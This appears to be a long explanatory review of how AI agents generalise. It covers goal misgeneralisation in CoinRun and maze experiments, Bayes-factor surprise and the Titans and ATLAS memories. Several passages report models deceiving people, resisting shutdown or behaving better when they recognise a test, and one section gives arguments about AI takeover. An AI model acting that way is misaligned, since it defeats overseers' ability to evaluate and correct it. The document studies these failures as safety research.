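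Holder and colleagues illustrate the types of novelty with chess. The board might gain extra columns, or rooks and bishops might swap starting positions. Capturing an opponent's piece might remove one of the agent's own, or captured pieces might return after a delay. The objective could change, so that a player wins by capturing one piece of each type.

An agent got credit for detection only if it raised its first alarm after the change. The evaluators also recorded how many games or images it needed to notice the change. To score adaptation, they compared the agent with a strong baseline agent that had no special means of handling novelty. One score divided the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another was the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change, so 0.5 meant no advantage. If the baseline won 80% of games before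 the change and 30% after it, and the agent won 60% after it, the two scores would be 0.75 and 0.67. The evaluators also scored the first and last tenths of the games after a change separately, to distinguish an agent that coped immediately from one that recovered later.

Several teams built agents that predict what should happen next and treat a failed prediction as a sign of novelty. One of these, HYDRA, then looks for changes to its model of the world that would explain what it observed. Another, Coltrane, looks for the smallest such change and adjusts its planning to match. Revising a model this way can be much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, which often needs millions of attempts.

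Holder and colleagues call these methods significant advances but give no overall scores for the programme, so it is hard to tell how reliably the agents adapted. They report that good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it. Some agents coped without adapting because their approach didn't rely on whatever had changed. For instance, an agent that chooses chess moves by searching through the current rules has no opening habits to unlearn when rooks and bishops swap places. Being able to describe a change also did little to help agents adapt. In a related study that introduced new physics into an Angry Birds simulator, people adapted better than the agents.

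Keeping the teams separate made the surprises more realistic but the results harder for outside reviewers to check. Most of the tasks were games, where an agent can lose several times while it works out the new rules. A surgical robot or a car at a dark junction may not get a second attempt, so it may need to ask for help or use a fallback before it has learned enough to adapt.

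## Do a system's goals carry over to situations it was not trained on?

A system can keep all its skills in an unfamiliar situation and still fail by pursuing the wrong goal, like a driverless car that drives flawlessly to the wrong address. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from a *capability generalization failure*, in which the system loses a skill, as when a car that drives well on dry roads skids on its first icy one. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one causes.

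In this research, a "goal" is a description of a system's behaviour and doesn't imply that the system wishes for anything. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path in a small grid world was better explained by it heading for a particular square or by it following a fixed rule about which way to move from each square. They calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent was goal-directed if it always went to the square where its target used to be. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually infer an agent's goal by watching what it does.

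### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated the CoinRun failure that Plaut and his collaborators used to test asking for help. In the training levels, the obstacles changed constantly, but the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random in tests, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall.

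The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount on every training level, just as the straight and capped rules for the spring both had zero loss on every measurement. The agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. For example, they rewarded another agent only for opening chests, and trained it in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

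A raw success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. So the agent probably got most of its coins because they happened to lie in its path.

Different parts of the agent learned different substitute goals. Its network had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic gave a higher value to the spot just before the wall, so an engineer who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

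### How much variety is enough?

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that percentage reduced it further. The original levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end, so nothing in them distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs in training therefore depends on the task, and an engineer may not know in advance which features to vary.

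*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, she always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. The assistant might keep booking restaurants after the pandemic began, even if it could predict that she would rather have a video call. Any training period has many conditions that stay fixed, such as the absence of a major war, and nobody can vary them all. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

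Another approach changes which training levels count most. Suppose going right fails in one training level in 1,000 and loses the full reward of 1 there. An agent that ignores the coin then loses only 0.001 per level on average, and an imperfect training process may never correct such a small loss. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets, so its regret on the unusual level is 1. A method that minimises the largest regret must therefore take that level into account, however rare it is.

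*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomised levels still produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. The guarantee depends on which levels the training can include. If the coin is at the right-hand wall in every available level, an agent that simply runs to the wall has no regret.

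Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without giving it any reward information from the new levels. Their method, ACE, used images from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. When it was instead trained to maximise the average of both candidates, with no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%.

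The researchers describe the first result as a more than fourfold improvement because the ACE agent beat the simple program by 16.2 points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of levels, and unlike the standard agent, it had practised on the new kind of level. ACE is proprietary, and the company behind it ran the test.

Shah and colleagues discuss a more general approach, in which a system keeps every goal that fits its training data and defers to a person when those goals would lead to different actions. A system that acted only when an action was acceptable under every goal might hardly ever act, because with enough candidate goals, almost any action will conflict with some of them.

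### Which goals persist through later training?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents in unfamiliar mazes did not generally act erratically or pursue whatever they were trained on last. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 had a further stage of training, in most cases with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs.

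The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the modelled probability of choosing A is 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

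Shape usually influenced those preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A bias found in one set-up therefore may not hold in another, even when both use simple mazes.

Agents often continued to favour features of the first object they were trained on, even after training on a second object that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would tend to value the cross shape strongly and blackness only weakly. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

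Brown and Young could predict much of this from the sequence of training tasks. Their method assigns a value to each feature and simulates how those values would change as the agent earned more reward. This is encouraging for forecasting an agent's goals before deployment, but colours and shapes in a maze are much easier to list than the features that might influence a large language model. Developers also train such models in several stages, and Brown and Young cite recent studies in which further training on a new objective produced unexpected and worrying behaviour.

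### Would an agent far from its training be harmless?

An argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seems to limit how bad these failures could be. Gradient descent improves a part of a network only if that part affects the network's output on training examples. Otherwise the gradient for its parameters is zero, so a part that is inactive throughout training can't become intelligent. Deliberately harmful behaviour takes intelligence, so it has to use parts that were active during training.

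The forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes Christiano's remark and restates it as the stronger conjecture that when a situation is too different from an agent's training for the agent to be aligned (to pursue the goals its designers intended), it is also too different for the agent to act intelligently. If that were true, an agent in a very strange situation might act erratically, but it would not competently pursue a bad goal.

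CoinRun is a counterexample to the conjecture. The agent used its ability to run and jump on every training level, and it ran and jumped just as well after the coin moved. This is consistent with Christiano's original remark, which allows for machinery from training to cause harm under different conditions. Moving the coin was enough to separate the agent's behaviour from the intended goal, and the conjecture implies that its skills should have failed too, even though a defender of the conjecture could call the change small.

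Other changes do remove the skills. Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent receives, which makes the agent incompetent. Because skills and goals can depend on different features, no single measure of distance from the training data can show whether a system is safe. According to one reply to the forum question, the abstractions behind a system's alignment may fail before those behind its abilities.

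Skills may also carry over further than goals. If a system misunderstands the controls of a new game, its moves fail and it can correct the mistake. A wrong goal need not cause any failed moves, so ordinary experience may never correct it. Even explicit feedback may not help. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit locations in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the partner used the worst possible order, the agent still followed it, even though its observations included the rewards and penalties it was getting. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

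Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training. Later training can build on those concepts, whereas the CoinRun agent started with no concept of a coin. This makes a language model more likely to learn the intended goal, though it can represent honesty accurately without acting honestly.

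Another participant in the forum discussion proposes shutting the system down whenever its inputs look unlike its training data. For example, a factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw the sky would stop. A critic replies that a new machine in the factory might look ordinary enough to pass the check and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. The earlier CoinRun tests support the critic, because established detectors did no better than chance at identifying when the agent should ask for help.

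### From chat to longer tasks

Developers teach language models much of their good behaviour through conversations, but these models now also browse the web, write software and work for hours with little supervision. In a chat, a harmful request is usually visible in the user's message. During a long task, harm can also come from a series of steps that each look ordinary, or from how the model gets around an obstacle. A model that has learned to refuse certain kinds of request may not have learned to avoid the same outcomes when it acts.

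It can be hard to tell whether a failure is goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that gave detailed answers to a question about shoplifting, despite training meant to make it harmless. They suggest that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" was always a good goal. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If the raters preferred detailed answers even to harmful questions, the model was doing what its training rewarded.

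More recent evidence is mixed. Carlsmith cites experiments where models deceived people or resisted being shut down. He argues that in most of these cases the models were pursuing recognisable aims, such as being helpful or finishing the task, so the results are not clear examples of strange new goals. He also thinks that good behaviour has carried over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs, and that these successes should count as evidence as well as the failures. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how often models fail on long tasks.

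Plaut's tests on simulated tasks with tools offer a rough indication. A prompt about when to quit made the models safer, so they were capable of more caution than they showed by default. But the experiment compared different prompts, so it does not show whether the models would have been more careful in a chat. To measure that, researchers could present the same decision as a question in a conversation and as a step in a long task.

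### When unusual situations look like tests

Even a careful experiment of this kind can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers invent rare, high-stakes situations to see how a model would behave in them, but the model may recognise the test because such situations hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and behaves well 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the test scenarios, its score will be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will behave well there 80% of the time. Testing it on more scenarios of the same kind would make the 98% figure more precise but no closer to 80%.

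In a discussion of Seth Herd's essay *Broadening the training set for alignment*, one reader asks whether models ever mistake real use for a test, as would be expected if novelty makes them suspicious. Another participant replies that Gemini 3 often does. Such mistakes could help if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but nobody should count on a model making them when it matters most. These comments are informal impressions, and they don't establish how often models recognise tests or how much that changes their behaviour.

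### Training on a wider range of decisions

Herd proposes reducing the number of situations that are unfamiliar to a system. He compares alignment to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the network was trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is only slightly unfamiliar, but a two-tined wooden fork viewed from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several ways at once. He thinks training a chatbot and hoping its values will still hold if it gains great power is like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

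Developers would therefore train models directly on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, how to respond to an argument that their real goal is something else, and whether to use influence over people for supposedly good ends. They would also vary features that should not affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the task. Herd thinks a small share of such examples could help without much extra cost. The 2% result in CoinRun is consistent with this, although the researchers knew exactly which feature to vary.

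One commenter asks which features are relevant for a language model, and how anyone could cover them when there are so many. Herd replies that nobody really knows. A model might represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training could strengthen only the narrower one. He concludes that a simple target, such as following instructions from particular people, is probably easier to hit than a complex balance of values.

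His main worry is that the training could amount to lying to a system that reasons well. Nearly all of a system's training might reward gaining power, while a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. If the system reasons well, it might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Brown and Young's finding that early preferences survive later training gives this worry some support, although their agents were not reasoning about themselves. Herd's method is safest when the additional lessons agree with what the rest of the training rewards.

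A reader claims that Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising tests. Herd accepts this and says the attempt seems to have backfired. He suspects the examples were too few and too alike, so more varied ones might work better. That is plausible, but a model that also recognises the new examples would pass more tests without becoming any safer.

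### When people don't know what they want

Broader training assumes that someone can label the right answer. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong describes a case where people might not be able to. An AI chief executive, trained to raise the value of a company's shares, has the company develop semi-sentient teddy bears grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. It gives prototypes to shareholders. The government then bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders keep rare and very capable companions that raise their social status, as the AI had planned from the start.

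The plan is unfamiliar to the AI and also falls outside what Armstrong calls the human training distribution, the real and imagined situations about which people already have preferences. Most people have no settled view on the morality of such teddy bears. They would have to compare them with pets, servants or medical uses of human tissue, and their verdict might depend on which comparison they thought of first. There may therefore be no settled human preference for the system to discover, whereas in the spring experiment the table is either there or not, even if the learner can't see it.

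A system could ask people before acting, as in Plaut's proposal, but their answer might depend on how the system described the choice. It could also avoid anything morally ambiguous. Armstrong points out that this has drawbacks, because almost any large plan has unusual side effects. For example, the company might hire someone who later spends their salary on making the same teddy bears. He therefore thinks a very capable system must learn to extend human values to new cases in roughly the way people do. He admits that people's conclusions in such cases are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks they are rarely disastrous.

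### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. They say a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and create a world with almost nothing that people value. In his response to the book, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that optimising slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, a less demanding target because such systems don't have to share human goals for the distant future.

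Carlsmith imagines one AI guided by honesty and another guided by "schmonesty", a different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but departs from honesty in some other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect trouble because the two concepts differ. Carlsmith replies that the difference matters only if it appears in the dangerous situations the system will actually face and the resulting behaviour would be catastrophic. Image classifiers can still recognise most new pictures of cats, even though their vulnerability to tiny changes in pixels shows that their concepts differ from human ones.

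The comparison with image classifiers is weakest when a system is also pursuing an ambitious objective. A system looking for the best way to make money may search through many plans and could settle on one that breaks the spirit of a rule without triggering its aversion to breaking the rule. The search would then be exploiting a flaw in that aversion, whereas a new photograph of a cat isn't designed to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith recognises this problem, called the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and expects it to be worst when a system has many easy routes to power. He therefore also wants to restrict what systems can do.

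The required reliability is also much higher. A system that rejected 99.9% of harmful opportunities would still act on 1,000 out of every million. Carlsmith suggests that if a few copies of an AI misbehaved, developers could use the others to help deal with them. But copies with the same parameters may fail together, as when hundreds of Waymo's cars requested help during the same power cut. His argument also leaves aside systems that fake good behaviour during training. It therefore shows that strange motives need not be catastrophic, but not that a particular system is safe.

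### Updating desires too much or too little

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers what happens if a system's goals keep changing as it learns. He imagines a "brain-like" AI that learns beliefs and desires through separate processes. In a person, being told the capital of Uganda changes beliefs, while enjoying a new hobby changes desires. A capable system has to keep updating its beliefs, but its designers might be able to limit updates to its desires.

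If training updates a system's desires too much, they come to match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. For example, if the reward depends on people's approval, the system may learn to want approval by any means, including threats. If training updates the desires too little, the system keeps whatever desires it formed early on, which may depend on accidents of its training. Those early desires also rest on vague concepts such as "helpfulness". The different things people mean by helpfulness usually go together in familiar situations, but a new technology could separate them, and the system's fixed desire would not determine which one to follow.

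Byrnes looks for a middle way in selective updating. He notes that people sometimes avoid trying cigarettes because they don't want to start wanting them. He also suggests that learning changes human compassion mainly when other people are physically present, and that compassion stays mostly fixed otherwise. That could explain why people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they could get away with it. He doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AI.

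One commenter objects that current language models already apply human morality quite well to unfamiliar cases, using what they learned from human culture. Byrnes agrees that today's models are mostly fine, but attributes this to their imitation of human text. He expects reinforcement learning to increasingly influence later systems, which would make the quality of the reward more important. Feedback on an unfamiliar situation could teach a system what helpfulness means there, or it could reward an exploit that nobody had foreseen. The people giving that feedback would also be judging the kind of situation they have the least experience with.

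## Why might learning more from unfamiliar inputs help?

In ordinary training, every example counts equally, whether the network has seen thousands like it or none. *Novelty-weighted learning* gives unfamiliar examples more influence by adding a weight to the usual update:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · w(x) · ∇L

As before, θ is the network's parameters, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The weight w(x) is larger when the example x is more novel or surprising. If w(x) is 1 for every example, the rule is ordinary gradient descent.

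"Novelty-weighted learning" is a label for several separate lines of work in neuroscience, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Some methods multiply the gradient by a weight. Others show the network certain examples more often, which has a similar effect because an example shown ten times as often contributes ten times as much to the average gradient.

Cross-entropy loss already gives surprising examples larger gradients, even without a weight. The gradient on the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gave to that answer. Its size is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the surprising example's gradient is about ten times as large. Weighting each example by its surprise, w(x) = −log p, raises that ratio to more than 400.

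### Learning in a world that changes without warning

The clearest mathematical case for learning more from unfamiliar inputs concerns a world that stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friend who walks from her office to a coffee shop every day. Her arrival time varies around a stable average until a new bridge opens and shortens her route.

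After each arrival, there are two possibilities. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of her usual time combines the new arrival with all the earlier ones. If the bridge has just opened, the earlier arrivals are useless. The best estimate then uses only the new arrival and the *prior*, which is what one would have believed before seeing any arrivals. Liakoni and colleagues proved that the ideal learner mixes these two answers and gives the fresh start a share of

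mS / (1 + mS).

S is the *Bayes factor surprise*, the probability of the observation under the prior divided by its probability under the current belief. The quantity m is the odds of a change, p/(1 − p), where p is now the chance that the world changes at each step.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a change after an observation equal the odds before it, m, multiplied by S. Odds of mS correspond to a probability of mS/(1 + mS), so the share is the probability that the world has just changed.

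If the chance of a change is 1%, the fresh start gets about 1% of the weight when the surprise S is 1, 50% when S is 100, and 91% when S is 1,000. If the chance of a change is 10%, the fresh start already gets 92% when S is 100.

Suppose the friend's walk usually takes 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, and that under the prior, any time up to an hour is equally likely. If she takes 20 minutes one day, S is about 1.5 and the fresh start gets less than 2% of the weight, so the ideal learner almost ignores the deviation. If she takes 10 minutes, S is about 620 and the fresh start gets 86%, so the learner largely starts again.

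A fixed learning rate can't both adapt quickly to changes and keep estimates steady between them. Suppose a learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new observation. It recovers from a change within a few steps, but in stable periods its estimate keeps wobbling, with a standard deviation 58% of that of a single observation. If it moves only 5% of the way each time, the wobble falls to 16%, but ten observations after a change, 60% of the old error remains.

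Liakoni and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations where a learner had to estimate a hidden average that sometimes jumped. The simulations covered 30 combinations of noise and change rate, with at least 100,000 steps in each run. The exact solution needs more memory as a run goes on, because it must track every moment when the last change might have happened. Some surprise-based approximations performed nearly as well with far less memory.

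One of these approximations, Variational SMiLe, keeps a running count of how many observations its belief effectively rests on. Suppose the count is 50 and a surprising observation gives the fresh start a share of 86%. Ignoring the prior, the count falls to 7, and the new observation raises it to 8. The next observation then has a weight of about 1/9 instead of 1/52, so one surprise speeds up learning from the observations that follow it.

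The proof has a limit for inputs that are truly new. S is large only if the observation is more likely under the prior than under the current belief. If an observation has a one-in-a-million chance under both, S is 1 and the fresh start gets only 1%. If it has zero probability under both, S is 0/0, which is undefined, like the importance weight for spring loads that never appear in training. The formula is ideal for changes that the designer's prior allows for, such as a shorter walk, but it doesn't help with a change that nobody thought to include.

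### When nobody knows how often the world changes

The formula also requires m, which a designer may not know. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) proposes a measure of surprise that does not require m. It depends on both how unlikely the observation was and how strongly the learner was committed to its belief.

They illustrate this with colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague thinks the first candidate has about a 75% chance and the second about 25%. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If the second candidate wins, the first colleague is more surprised on this measure, having expected the first candidate to win. But −log P is the same for both colleagues, because they gave that result the same probability.

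The measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard way to calculate how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions are the learner's current belief and the belief that a naive observer would form from the new observation alone. The learning rule then changes the learner's belief so that the same observation would be less surprising a second time.

In simulations by Liakoni and colleagues, this rule had low errors immediately after a change but high errors later. The rule puts a fixed limit on how certain the learner can become, so the learner stays ready for a change even when none is coming.

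### Surprise and learning in people and animals

People also seem to learn faster after a surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw an image and clicked one of the disks below it to bring up another. Once participants had learned which click led to which image, the experimenters changed some of the links without warning. Surprise affected how quickly people learned, and novelty affected where they explored.

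Other experiments suggest the same. Unexpectedly interrupting a video strengthened people's memory of what they had watched. In mice, a mismatch between the animal's movement and what it saw made connections in the visual cortex easier to change.

These results don't show that people or mice follow the ideal formula. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that experiments on "surprise" often measure different quantities, so the effects they find may not share a mechanism. In one study they cite, a simple heuristic explained human behaviour across several conditions better than the optimal algorithm for each condition. In another, people looking for rewards kept seeking novelty even when that was a poor strategy. The experiment with images is also evidence about surprise more than novelty, because it changed links between images participants already knew.

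### Replaying what went wrong

A reinforcement learning agent often stores its experiences and learns from each one many times. In the simplest version, it picks stored experiences at random. In *prioritised replay*, it picks an experience more often if it had predicted the outcome badly. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where r is the reward the agent received, V is its estimate of future reward and γ is the discount factor. The agent picks experience i with probability |δᵢ|ᵃ / Σ|δₖ|ᵃ, where a sets how much the errors matter.

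Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 experiences, of which 999 have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 10. Random replay picks the unusual one 0.1% of the time. Prioritised replay picks it 9% of the time if a is 1, and 1% of the time if a is 0.5. As the agent learns to predict that outcome, the error shrinks and so does the priority.

In prioritised replay, developers often scale down the updates from experiences that the agent replays frequently. If they correct fully for the extra replays, each experience has the same average influence as under random replay, and prioritising mainly changes when the agent learns from it. Prioritised replay therefore gives novel experiences more weight only if the correction is partial or absent. It also can't replay anything the agent hasn't already experienced.

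### Helping the examples or groups that do worst

Engineers can apply the same idea to a fixed set of examples by giving more weight to those with a high loss. The *focal loss*, for example, can multiply a classifier's usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. An example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.81.

Another option is to weight groups instead of single examples. *Worst-group training* minimises the loss of whichever group does worst, usually by raising the weights of high-loss groups during training. Suppose 99% of the patients in a set of chest X-rays are adults and 1% are children. Model A is wrong about 5% of the adults and 40% of the children, an overall error rate of 5.35%. Model B is wrong about 6% of the adults and 15% of the children, an overall rate of 6.09%. A developer who goes by the overall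 rate will choose A, but worst-group training favours B.

This gives some protection against shift. If the error rate within each group stays the same at a new hospital, model B's overall error rate can't exceed 15%, whatever the mix of adults and children, while model A's could reach 40% at a children's hospital. The guarantee applies only to new mixes of known groups, so it doesn't cover newborns if the training data had none. Somebody also has to define the groups in advance.

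Weighting examples also has much less effect once a network fits its training data almost perfectly. The loss and gradient on every example are then close to zero, so even multiplying them by a hundred barely changes the network. The network can still be wrong about a new child, even if it has memorised the few children in its training set.

### Rewarding an agent for exploring

A *curiosity reward* is a bonus that an agent earns for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple version adds b/√N to the ordinary reward, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and b sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns b and the hundredth earns b/10. If each state is a camera image, N would almost always be 1, because images hardly ever repeat exactly. Modirshanechi and colleagues mention *pseudo-counts*, which avoid this problem by also counting visits to similar states.

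Other versions use surprise in place of novelty and pay the agent when its prediction of what comes next is wrong. Faraji and colleagues cite research in which a surprise signal of this kind led agents to explore unknown environments without any external reward. (Pure noise is never predictable, so it can keep earning the bonus.)

Curiosity, unlike replay and group weights, changes which data the agent collects. It can lead the agent to situations that are new to it, but only if the training environment contains them. In CoinRun, a curious agent might explore parts of a level that it would otherwise run past, but it would still never find a coin away from the right-hand end, because no training level has one.

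### A memory that learns while it reads

The methods above mostly affect training, but a model can also keep learning while people use it. Most language models rely on *attention*, which compares each word with every earlier word in the passage, so doubling a passage's length roughly quadruples the computation. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a long-term memory to limit this computation. The memory is a small neural network whose parameters keep changing as the model reads.

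For each word, the model computes a *key*, which serves as a label, and a *value*, which is the content to store. The memory should output the value v when it receives the key k, so its loss is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², where M is the memory. In slightly different notation from the paper's, the update for word xₜ is

Uₜ = bₜUₜ₋₁ − cₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − aₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ.

Behrouz and colleagues measure surprise with the gradient ∇ℓ because it is large when the memory's output is far from the value. The step size cₜ sets how much the current surprise counts. The momentum term bₜ carries over part of the previous update, and aₜ makes old content fade. All three can vary from word to word.

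Suppose the memory is a single number M that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 4. The gradient of (M − 4)² is then −8. With c = 0.1, b = 0.5 and no forgetting, the first update moves the memory to 0.8. If the memory already predicts the next word perfectly, that word's gradient is zero, but half of the earlier update carries over and moves the memory to 1.2.

Behrouz and colleagues introduced momentum because important information may follow a surprising moment without being surprising itself. But in their equations, momentum prolongs the effect of the surprising word and adds no weight to the words after it. Any extra weight would have to come from the step size.

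The paper notes that the rule is equivalent to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay (steadily shrinking the parameters). Surprising words produce larger updates mostly because the rule uses a squared-error loss, and any such loss has this effect. Unusually, the updates continue after training has ended.

### How well does Titans work?

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards. At that size, the memory alone averaged 51.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a standard attention model. The best combinations of memory and attention reached 52.5%.

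The differences were larger on a test of finding a piece of information hidden in a long text. The models had trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On the hardest version of the test, with 16,000 tokens, the memory alone scored 80.6% and one model combining it with attention scored 95.2%. Three earlier models, TTT, Mamba2 and DeltaNet, scored 0%.

This result is weaker evidence for the benefit of surprise than it may seem. TTT and DeltaNet also make larger updates when their memory is wrong, but they have no mechanism for forgetting. When the researchers removed forgetting from the Titans memory, its accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%. Without momentum, it fell to 87.1%. They didn't test a version that stored every word with equal strength, which would have isolated the effect of surprise.

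Two other models in the same results come closer to such a test. Both can forget, but gated linear attention adds every word's value to its memory, while Gated DeltaNet stores the part that the memory got wrong. Gated DeltaNet scored higher by 1.4 points at 340 million parameters and by 2.0 points at 400 million. That suggests a small benefit from storing errors, although the two models differ in other details.

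*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) built a small version of Titans from scratch because the original code was not public and the description left several details open. This version didn't always beat established models, mainly because it had to split its input into short chunks. But adding the memory did improve on attention alone. In predicting which film a person would watch next, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below an established model's 0.45.

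They also tested whether the memory could keep learning after the rest of the model had stopped. They trained the model on 30% of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory learn from other articles in the collection. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly lowered it. One explanation they offer is that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

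That result is discouraging for learning from new material, but the experiment has limits. The models were so small that they predicted only about 5% of the hidden words correctly in their main language test, and the new articles came from the same collection as the training articles. Titans was also designed to remember the current text, which is easier than getting better at reading all later texts.

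### Measuring surprise over several words

A single word may not show whether a passage is worth remembering. In "the door was not locked", each word is ordinary, but the sentence could matter a great deal in a detective story. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, therefore measure the memory's error over a window of the last n words:

Σ gᵢ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖², summed over those words.

Each gᵢ is between 0 and 1, so the model can leave out words unrelated to the rest. With n = 1, only the latest word counts, as in the current-surprise term of Titans.

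With 1.3 billion parameters, ATLAS averaged 57.6% on the common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for the Titans memory. The two did about equally well on a test of reasoning over documents of up to a million tokens. At ten million tokens, ATLAS's accuracy stayed above 80% while Titans' dropped. But ATLAS also stores a richer version of each key and uses a more advanced method to update its memory, so the window may explain only part of the difference.

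*ATLAS* also states that the model's main parameters don't change while it reads, and that normally nothing it learned carries over once its memory is cleared. A model of this kind could adapt to an unfamiliar style of writing halfway through a long document, then have to adapt again when the next document uses the same style, if its memory was cleared in between.

### From rare inputs to new ones

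Learning more from unfamiliar inputs might make a model more robust, because models tend to be weakest where they have the fewest examples. If a model estimates some quantity from 10,000 adults and 100 children, the typical error is about ten times as large for the children. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 1% of the average gradient unless its losses are unusually high.

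The CoinRun experiments suggest that giving unfamiliar inputs a little more influence could help a lot, since moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. If the coin had moved in only 0.02% of levels, weighting those levels by 100 would have given them about the same influence as 2%, but not as much variety. An agent that sees one unusual level a hundred times may memorize that level instead of learning the general lesson.

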